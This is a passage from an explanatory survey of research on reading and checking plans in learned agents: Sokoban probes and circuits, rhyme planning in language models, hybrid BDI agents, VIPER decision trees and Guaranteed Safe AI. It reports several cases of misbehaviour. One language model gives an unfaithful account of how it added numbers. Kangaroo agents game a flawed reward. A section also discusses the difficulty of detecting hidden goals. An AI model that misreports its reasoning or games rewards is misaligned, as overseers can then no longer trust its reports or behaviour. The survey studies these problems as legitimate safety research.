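A probe can succeed by reading something that merely accompanies the plan. To test whether the network used what the probe had found, Bush and colleagues added the probe's weights for a chosen answer to the numbers for a square:

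*g′* = *g* + *w*ₖ.

The researchers used 200 levels where the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short route. They added the "never" weights to squares on the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random weights of similar size.

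| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | With random weights | Agent pushes the box the long way | With random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results with random weights varied a lot between repetitions, but the trained weights did better on average in every layer. Edits could also correct mistakes. On 200 levels with a corridor that the agent normally sealed off, it solved none without extra time. Adding the right arrow near the entrance let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed.

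These levels were built to offer a clear choice. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tried to change individual steps on difficult ordinary levels, using a separately trained network of the same design. Their probe for box directions had an F1 of 0.86, but edits sent the box in the intended direction only 49.3% of the time. The success rate was 82.5% when only one of the three alternative directions had to work. The probe for the agent's own direction had an F1 of 0.72, but edits based on it worked only 7.1% of the time. A fairly accurate probe can therefore be almost useless for changing behaviour.

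When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually returned to a better plan. This recovery is useful in a game, but an operator who had changed the plan because of information the network lacked would have to keep editing it.

### The circuit that extends the plan

In a later paper, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, replaced the probes with a direct look at the network's parts. Each layer has 32 output *channels*, and each channel holds one number for every square. The researchers found that 59 of the 96 channels carried parts of the plan. One might be high, for example, on every square from which the agent will push a box to the right. They then examined the weights connecting these channels and found a procedure with four parts:

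1. Weights that respond to the picture of the board start short routes beside boxes and targets.
2. Other weights extend each route by a square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. Weaker weights allow it to turn.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it.
4. If two directions compete on a square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

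The second part contains some of the same knowledge as a STRIPS action. If "push right" is active on one square, the weights activate the square to its right, where the box would end up. A programmer wrote that effect into Shakey's planner, while the Sokoban network learned it in training.

Erasing what the 59 plan channels had stored from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Direct edits to the box channels changed the agent's move as intended 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits made with the earlier probe. For the channels that track the agent's own path, direct edits worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had given weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan.

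The researchers also used their account to make a successful prediction. They reasoned that stronger extension weights would keep longer routes stable, so they multiplied those weights by 1.4. The agent then solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, counting the outer walls.

The researchers also found a mismatch between the reward and what the network had learned. Each step reduced the reward during training, but the plan channels contain no measure of a route's length. The network tends to choose short routes only because they usually connect a box to a target first, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two paths. The mismatch is harmless here, but safety researchers would want to find this kind of difference in a more capable agent.

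It is less clear whether this procedure counts as search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. The 2025 paper describes competing routes and likens the strength of their activations to an estimate of value, though an unusual one because it does not account for route length.

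### Which safety properties come back

Researchers can recover *inspectability*, with a measured error rate, but only for the concepts they choose to look for. An engineer can see where the agent will probably push each box, which she couldn't have learned from the raw numbers. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stored a list of moves, such as "left in three steps' time". Those probes did only slightly better than the baseline, despite having 10,240 weights. Probing can therefore reject a wrong guess about how a network plans, but not establish that researchers have considered every correct one. Of the network's 96 channels, 21 still have no label.

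*Correctability* returns less fully. The edits show that the plan on the map affects behaviour, which is the best evidence that the probe hasn't just found a coincidence. They also allow something close to a *faithful explanation*, since a researcher can change part of the plan and see whether the next move changes, much as Debrief did with facts about a fighter pilot's situation. But on hard levels the edits work only half the time, which makes them much less reliable than deleting a sentence from Shakey's model. The "never" weights are not an enforceable constraint either, because they only discourage a route, and nothing blocks the agent if they fail.

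Finding plans inside the network doesn't restore *verifiability*. The trained agent always takes its highest-scoring move and the game has no chance events, so a single run shows whether it solves a given level. But even with no inner walls, there are about 24 trillion ways to place the agent, four boxes and four targets on the grid. The probes and the circuit don't provide a proof that covers them all, and the agent fails on 2.7% of unseen test levels.

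The network is also small, with 1.29 million weights in the 2024 version. Sokoban suits this method unusually well because the whole board is visible and each square has its own place in the network, so researchers know where to look. Language models have no equivalent map of squares. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a different type of network and preliminary results from a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

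### Rhymes planned ahead

Researchers looking for plans inside a language model can start with poetry, because a rhyming line has to end with one of a few words. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

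To see how it got there, they built a partial copy of the model from 30 million *features*, units that people can often label by looking at the texts that activate them. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" in the original model, it tended to end the line with "habit" instead. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

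Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also showed that the model gave an unfaithful account of how it added 36 and 59. The model estimated the sum and worked out the last digit separately, but when they asked for its method, it described carrying the one.

Researchers disagree about how common such planning is. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 openly available models by adding the average difference between two rhyme families to the activations near the end of the first line. This changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. One model's line "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They conclude that planning is universal in such models, even those with 1 billion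 weights.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) used a stricter test. In the larger models of all three families studied, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B this switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time, though the estimate rests on five pairs of prompts. In every other model, including one with 70 billion weights, it had almost no effect. Those models kept using the activations at the last word of the first line, and changing those did switch the rhyme.

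The two results are compatible, because Maar and colleagues made their change at whichever position worked best, and that last word was one of the options. A model that goes back to "wing" when it produces the rhyme can still prepare for the rhyme in the middle of the line, but it may not have chosen a word in advance. Ma and Rui's result is a reason not to rely on probes alone to read plans, because in most of their models the probe found information at a place where the model wasn't using it.

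### Beliefs and intentions

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) looks for items that resemble a BDI agent's beliefs. It uses probes to read an agent's position in a grid, whether it has a key and the status of a door. It takes these readings before the model starts its written reasoning and again just before it acts, to check whether a belief changed in between. No situation appears in both the training and the test data, so a probe can't score well by memorising situations.

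A model can also contain the right information and fail to use it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) gives the example of someone who shares their first finished creative project and gets a list of improvements. Probes could detect what the sender wanted in the model's activations several layers before that information affected the output. In some models the information never properly affected the output, though changing activations along a closely related direction could make it do so.

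Inserting a belief into a model has had measurable but limited effects. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) compared a model's activations before and after training it to hold a belief, then added the difference to the original model's activations. At the most effective strength and depth, this shifted answers by 13.9, 5.8 and 7.5 points in the three models tested.

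In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) work from a model's outputs instead, inferring a belief and testing how well it predicts what the model does. The predictions generally improve as models become more capable, and Smolin and Wilder conclude that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs. This supports using the word "belief", but it doesn't show where a belief is stored or how to change it.

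Hidden long-term goals would be harder to detect with a probe than rhymes or the status of a door, because training a probe requires examples with known answers. Bush and colleagues got these by observing where the agent later pushed each box. If a goal affected a model's behaviour only in rare circumstances, researchers could watch the model for a long time without collecting any examples to train on.

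## Hybrid agents: learned components under explicit rules and checkers

A *hybrid agent* combines learned components with explicit rules, plans or checkers. Engineers can keep the agent's goals in an ordinary program and give a trained network narrower jobs, so they don't have to search the network for the goals. How much of the older safety case still holds depends on which jobs the network gets and what checks its output before the agent acts.

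### An explicit agent in charge

In *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025), Virginia Dignum and Frank Dignum propose starting with a traditional agent and letting a language model fill in specific parts, such as the practical details of a complex action. The traditional agent would check that the action had the expected result. They concede that their research community "failed to communicate and leverage their own work"; their 2008 survey had found limited use of BDI languages.

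Their main complaint about language models is that a model that behaved well before may not do so next time. A model asked to book flights to a conference might choose a flight home after the last session. The next time, it might choose one on the morning of the last day because that flight is on sale. Careful instructions would prevent this, but the user has to think of them in advance. They also worry that a model's data can fail to match the world. If the person the user wants to meet is busy, an agent may book a meeting with someone else who is free.

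Dignum and Dignum argue that a bad action can be worse than no action. When an explicit agent has no suitable plan, it can ask the user, who can fix the problem straight away. A wrong booking may lead other agents to change hotels and meetings, and the user may not notice until there is a lot to undo. On this view, it is partly an advantage that a BDI agent stops when no plan applies, at least where stopping is harmless.

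Explicit messages can also prevent misunderstandings. Suppose a user wants to avoid a visitor and asks the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. An agent that gets the request in ordinary English might ask the visitor and mention who wants to know. Traditional agents can avoid this because they have separate message types for "tell me if you know" and "find out for me".

Keeping beliefs in a separate store makes them easier to correct, too. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, give the example of telling a language model that Google has a new chief executive. The model can use the new name for the rest of the conversation, but its weights don't change, so the next user gets the old answer.

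In *The Cognitive Hourglass*, Ricci, Mariani and colleagues (2024) similarly want people to design and control agents through concepts such as beliefs and goals, whatever the underlying technology.

Dignum and Dignum's paper is an argument without experiments, and parts of it understate what language agents can do. They write that most such agents keep no lasting memory of past interactions, although the Smallville characters had one in 2023. The check they propose also depends on the plan being complete. An explicit agent can easily confirm that the return flight is on the right date, but it will accept a flight that leaves before the last session ends unless someone has included that end time in the plan.

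### A BDI agent with plans in English

Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso (2024), in *BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments*, built a hybrid called NatBDI. It runs the usual BDI cycle, but its beliefs and plans are English sentences. They tested it in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of elementary-school science tasks such as melting ice. One of its plans is:

- **Goal:** get the metal pot.
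- **Conditions:** you are in the kitchen, and you see the cupboard closed.
- **Steps:** open the cupboard; take the metal pot.

Suppose that the agent has to melt some water and its plan for that begins with getting the pot.

1. The simulation describes the room. NatBDI splits the description into sentences and stores them as beliefs, replacing the previous ones.
2. The interpreter looks up plans for the goal "get the metal pot" and finds the one above.
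3. A language model called RoBERTa, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, compares every condition with every belief.
4. Each condition follows from at least one belief, so the plan applies. The agent opens the cupboard and takes the pot.

The third step gives these answers for the two relevant beliefs:

| Condition | "This room is called the kitchen" | "You see a cupboard, the cupboard door is closed" |
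|---|---|---|
| You are in the kitchen | Follows | Does not follow |
| You see a closed cupboard | Does not follow | Follows |

If *B* is the set of beliefs and *C* the set of conditions, the plan applies when

⋀_{*c* ∈ *C*} ⋁_{*b* ∈ *B*} follows(*b*, *c*),

that is, when every condition follows from some belief. An AgentSpeak interpreter also tests conditions against beliefs, but it uses exact matching and written rules. In NatBDI, "follows" is a trained network's judgement. The programmer no longer has to anticipate how the simulation will word things, but can no longer be sure that a plan starts only when its conditions hold.

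The formula makes the agent sensitive to both kinds of mistake. If RoBERTa recognises a true condition 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, an agent that needs five plans with two conditions each will recognise all ten conditions only about 60% of the time. False matches become more likely as the agent holds more beliefs. With 20 beliefs and a 1% chance of a false match for each, the agent will accept a false condition about 18% of the time.

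A model checker could still prove that NatBDI's interpreter starts a plan only if RoBERTa accepts every condition. It would treat RoBERTa's answers as arbitrary inputs, as Dennis and her co-authors treated sensor reports in their satellite study. The proof would not cover whether RoBERTa's answers were correct.

When no plan applies, or a plan fails, NatBDI hands control to a second network, which learned to choose actions from rewards. Ichida and colleagues limited this fallback to 50 actions. They varied the number of written plans in two tasks, finding a non-living thing and melting a substance:

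| Task | Written plans | Average score (maximum 1) | Part of score earned by fallback | Actions from plans | Actions from fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 0 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0 | 50 |
| Find | 15 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 6.25 | 24 |
| Find | 30 | 0.98 | 0 | 9.19 | 4 |
| Melt | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 | 50 |
| Melt | 7 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 10.89 | 33.33 |
| Melt | 13 | 0.67 | 0 | 20.89 | 16.67 |

A few written plans made a large difference, especially in the harder task. With all 13 plans for melting, the fallback still supplied 44% of the actions and earned nothing. Its average of 16.67 actions is consistent with using all 50 of its actions in three of the nine versions of the task. Some versions had complications such as a broken stove, and the written plans did not cover all of them.

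Those 50 actions are harmless in a simulated kitchen, but the agent takes them at the point where an ordinary BDI agent would have stopped. Nobody wrote them, and no condition restricts them. A designer who shares Dignum and Dignum's view could replace the fallback with a question to the user.

The quality of the learned judgement also mattered. When Ichida and colleagues replaced RoBERTa with a model one-sixteenth its size, the score with all the plans fell from 0.98 to 0.69 on the finding task and from 0.67 to 0.23 on the melting task. Today's models are far larger than RoBERTa and would probably make fewer mistakes. But they would also be a much stronger baseline than the fallback network, so the experiment doesn't show that written plans would still help a current language agent.

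An agent can also use learned components only for input and output. In *Let Me Talk to You!*, Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando use language models to let existing Jason agents understand and write messages in ordinary language. A misread message could still give an agent a false belief, but its written rules would determine what it did with that belief.

### Where researchers put the learning

Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, reviewed 98 papers and sorted them by the part of the BDI cycle that used machine learning. Some papers count more than once:

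| Part of the cycle | Papers |
|---|---|
| Planning: writing, choosing or improving plans | 62 |
| Representing beliefs | 46 |
| Revising beliefs, for example when they conflict | 7 |
| Filtering out unsuitable intentions | 3 |
| Generating the options an agent will consider | 0 |

Of the 98 papers, 81 dealt with planning, belief representation or both. Agiollo and Omicini suggest that the other parts of a BDI agent attract less work because they often need output that someone can verify against strict constraints, which is hard to get from an opaque network. But planning needs verification just as much. Much of a BDI agent's predictability came from its written plans, and 51 of the planning papers use learning to generate new plans.

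Agiollo and Omicini describe plan verification as underdeveloped, although they don't count how many papers attempt it. They note that only a few plan-generating systems produce plans in a formal notation. Most produce ordinary text, which a model checker like AJPF can't read. Some systems test their plans by trying them out, which can reveal failures but can't cover every case.

They also criticise the field because only 25 of the 98 systems let the learned part keep learning while the agent runs. A fixed network may become outdated as its surroundings change. But keeping the network fixed helps with safety, because earlier tests still describe the same component, whereas each update would require new tests.

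These figures include systems other than hybrids controlled by an explicit agent. Agiollo and Omicini included any design whose parts they could match to beliefs, desires or intentions, so their survey includes Smallville. Many of the 98 systems are language agents with no BDI interpreter to enforce anything.

A shared formal vocabulary might make language models easier to connect to explicit reasoners. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) defines one that lets a user look up which beliefs led to a desire, or which plan belongs to an intention. That would make records of an agent's reasoning easier to search and compare. But if a language model fills in the records, the reasons it gives could be as unfaithful as any other explanation it writes.

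### Turning a trained policy into a readable one

Engineers can also train a network first and then replace it with something easier to check. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method that turns a trained network into a decision tree. At first the network plays the game itself, and an ordinary algorithm trains a tree to copy its moves. The tree then plays, the network supplies the move it would have made in each situation, and the algorithm trains a new tree on all the examples so far.

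VIPER gives more weight to situations where a mistake would be costly. If *V*(*s*) is the reward the teacher expects from situation *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) the reward it expects after making move *a* there, the weight is

*V*(*s*) − minₐ *Q*(*s*, *a*).

In the video game Pong, the weight is close to zero while the ball is far from the player's paddle and large when the ball is about to pass it. Concentrating on such moments keeps the tree small. VIPER needed 769 nodes to play Atari's version of Pong perfectly, while a similar method without the weights needed 7,967.

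Bastani and colleagues also made a toy version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes, which played perfectly in 50 test games. The researchers then tried to prove that the tree would never miss the ball. The field was 20 units high and the ball moved at least one unit up or down per step, so it needed at most 40 steps to cross the field and return. It was therefore enough to prove that a ball starting in the upper half always gets back there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies after every return.

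The ball's position can take infinitely many values, so a program can't try them all. But the tree's rules and the ball's movement could both be written as linear formulae, so a program called Z3 could search for a starting position that broke the requirement. Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues fixed this by adding one rule at the top of the tree, and found that a slightly longer paddle would also work. With either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree would never lose.

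The original network didn't make this mistake, but Bastani and colleagues had no way of knowing whether it made others. The proof applies only to the tree, so an engineer who wants the guarantee has to use the tree instead of the network.

They had no model of how Atari Pong worked, so they couldn't prove the same thing about the tree for that game. They could only check whether small changes to the tree's input would change its move, which took under three seconds per position. The same check on a network took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four positions and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

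VIPER's trees aren't always readable. The tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes, which a program can still check but few people could follow. It also scored slightly lower than the network it copied.

### What a readable Pong player revealed

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) makes agents easier to read by restricting their inputs to concepts that people understand. The agents receive a list of objects in the game, and hand-written functions calculate relations between them, such as distance. A small network learns to play from these relations, and VIPER turns it into a decision tree.

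In Pong, the tree mostly compared the heights of the two paddles and made little use of the ball's position. The game makes the opponent follow the ball, so the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball were over 99% correlated, and copying the opponent worked nearly as well as following the ball.

Delfosse and colleagues tested this by making the opponent invisible while it continued to play. Their agents' scores dropped to the level of random play, and so did those of ordinary networks that had learned from screen images, which suggests that those networks had relied on the opponent too. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced the networks had not revealed this reliance. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, so a person looking at one would probably have assumed that the network was relying on the ball.

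The researchers removed the opponent from the objects the agent could use, and the resulting agent played well whether or not the opponent was visible. Bastani and colleagues had avoided the problem in 2018, perhaps by accident, because their Atari decision tree received only data about the ball and its own paddle.

Another game, Kangaroo, had a fault in its rewards. The player is supposed to climb up and rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, and the agents learned to do that. They were pursuing the goal they had been given, so the designers had to correct it. They added a reward for getting closer to the baby, which led the agent to complete the level.

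Across nine Atari games, the readable agents with human guidance did about as well as the image-based networks or better. But they had an important advantage: a program read the objects' positions almost perfectly from the game's memory. When Delfosse and colleagues tested network-based versions with some objects missing and the positions slightly wrong, performance dropped noticeably in only one game. Lists of objects also leave out things such as the layout of a maze. Most importantly, people chose which objects and relations the agent could use. Making those choices is manageable for Pong, but making them for a household robot would bring back some of the work that made Cyc so expensive.

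### A learned system proposes and a checker decides

Another option is to leave the learned system opaque and check each of its outputs. In LeanPlan, a language model writes proofs for its heuristics, and the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects each proof. By 2026, AI systems were also writing Lean proofs of research results in mathematics.

Lean's core is a small program that checks each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic, whether the proof came from a professor, a language model or a random generator. The system that writes proofs can therefore become much larger and stranger without making an accepted proof less reliable.

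Mathematics suits this arrangement because the statement to prove is exact and its truth doesn't change with events in the physical world. Someone still has to check that the formal statement and any new definitions mean what the mathematician intended, but these are usually much shorter than the proof. Failed attempts use only computing time, so a system can make thousands.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending the approach to AI systems that act in the world. It calls for three components: a mathematical model of how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm rather than a promise that harm is impossible.

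Toy Pong already has all three components. A delivery robot would need much more:

| Component | Toy Pong | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| World model | How the ball bounces and the paddle moves | How people, doors, floors and the robot's own parts behave |
| Specification | The ball never gets past the paddle | The robot does not injure anyone, block an exit or damage property |
| Verifier | Z3 | A program that can check the robot's decisions against both of the above |

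The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded this idea through its Safeguarded AI programme. The clearest successes of the general approach are still in settings where the rules are known, such as LeanPlan's and toy Pong. The two versions of Pong show how much depends on the world model. Bastani and colleagues had a perfect player for each version. The tree for the Atari game was about 25 times as large as the toy Pong tree, but the reason they gave for not proving it correct was that they didn't have the game's rules.

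Most agents in the world are like the Atari tree in that their designers don't have a complete description of what will happen after each action. The designers also can't let an agent make thousands of attempts at crossing a road, and the agent may have to act before a proof is ready.

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes a less ambitious design with the same division of labour. In its example, an agent manages a fleet of electric vehicles, and one battery overheats. A generative model suggests that recent fast charging caused a fault, and proposes running the vehicle at reduced power. Other components check the proposal against written rules and test it in a simulation. If the simulation predicts too much risk from the overheating, the system reduces the vehicle's power and alerts a person. If any check fails, it takes no action on the vehicle and requests help.

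Some of these protections do not need an accurate world model. The software lets the agent change a vehicle only through reversible commands with capped settings, so that limit holds whatever the generative model writes. The simulation does need an accurate model, because it can approve a harmful action if it leaves out something important about the battery.

### Who writes the specification

The main objection to Guaranteed Safe AI is that its specification and world model bring back the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Somebody has to define "injure" and "block an exit", and describe everything that could lead to either. Cyc's staff never finished a similar job for common sense. A more powerful verifier also does nothing to reveal hazards that nobody foresees.

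A narrow specification can also miss what its designers wanted. Bastani and colleagues trained a network to balance a pole on a moving cart, and it got a perfect score. They then tried to prove that the system was stable, meaning it would settle back to its target after a small disturbance. It wasn't, because they had rewarded the network only for keeping the pole above a certain height. They found the problem because they knew to check for stability.

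Supporters reply that people no longer have to write everything themselves. Language models already contain much knowledge about doors, batteries and injuries, and can help experts turn it into formal descriptions. LeanPlan lends this some support, since a model wrote and proved its heuristics at little cost.

But LeanPlan's model worked from an exact description of each domain, and Lean could check whether each proof was correct. Some of the planning descriptions that language models wrote were grammatically correct but incomplete, and no program can determine whether a world model is complete. A verifier would accept such a description and might then prove a dangerous plan safe.

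Researchers can catch some of these errors by comparing a world model's predictions with what happens, and by using runtime monitors like the one for the cruise-control agent to detect when the model's assumptions fail. This takes much less work than writing every fact by hand, and it may be enough for a warehouse or a battery, where engineers can measure most of what matters. It works less well for rare accidents, which may not appear in the data. Using one language model to write both the plan and the world model is also risky, because it could overlook the same hazard in both. A second model or a human expert might catch the omission, but only if they don't have the same gap in their knowledge.
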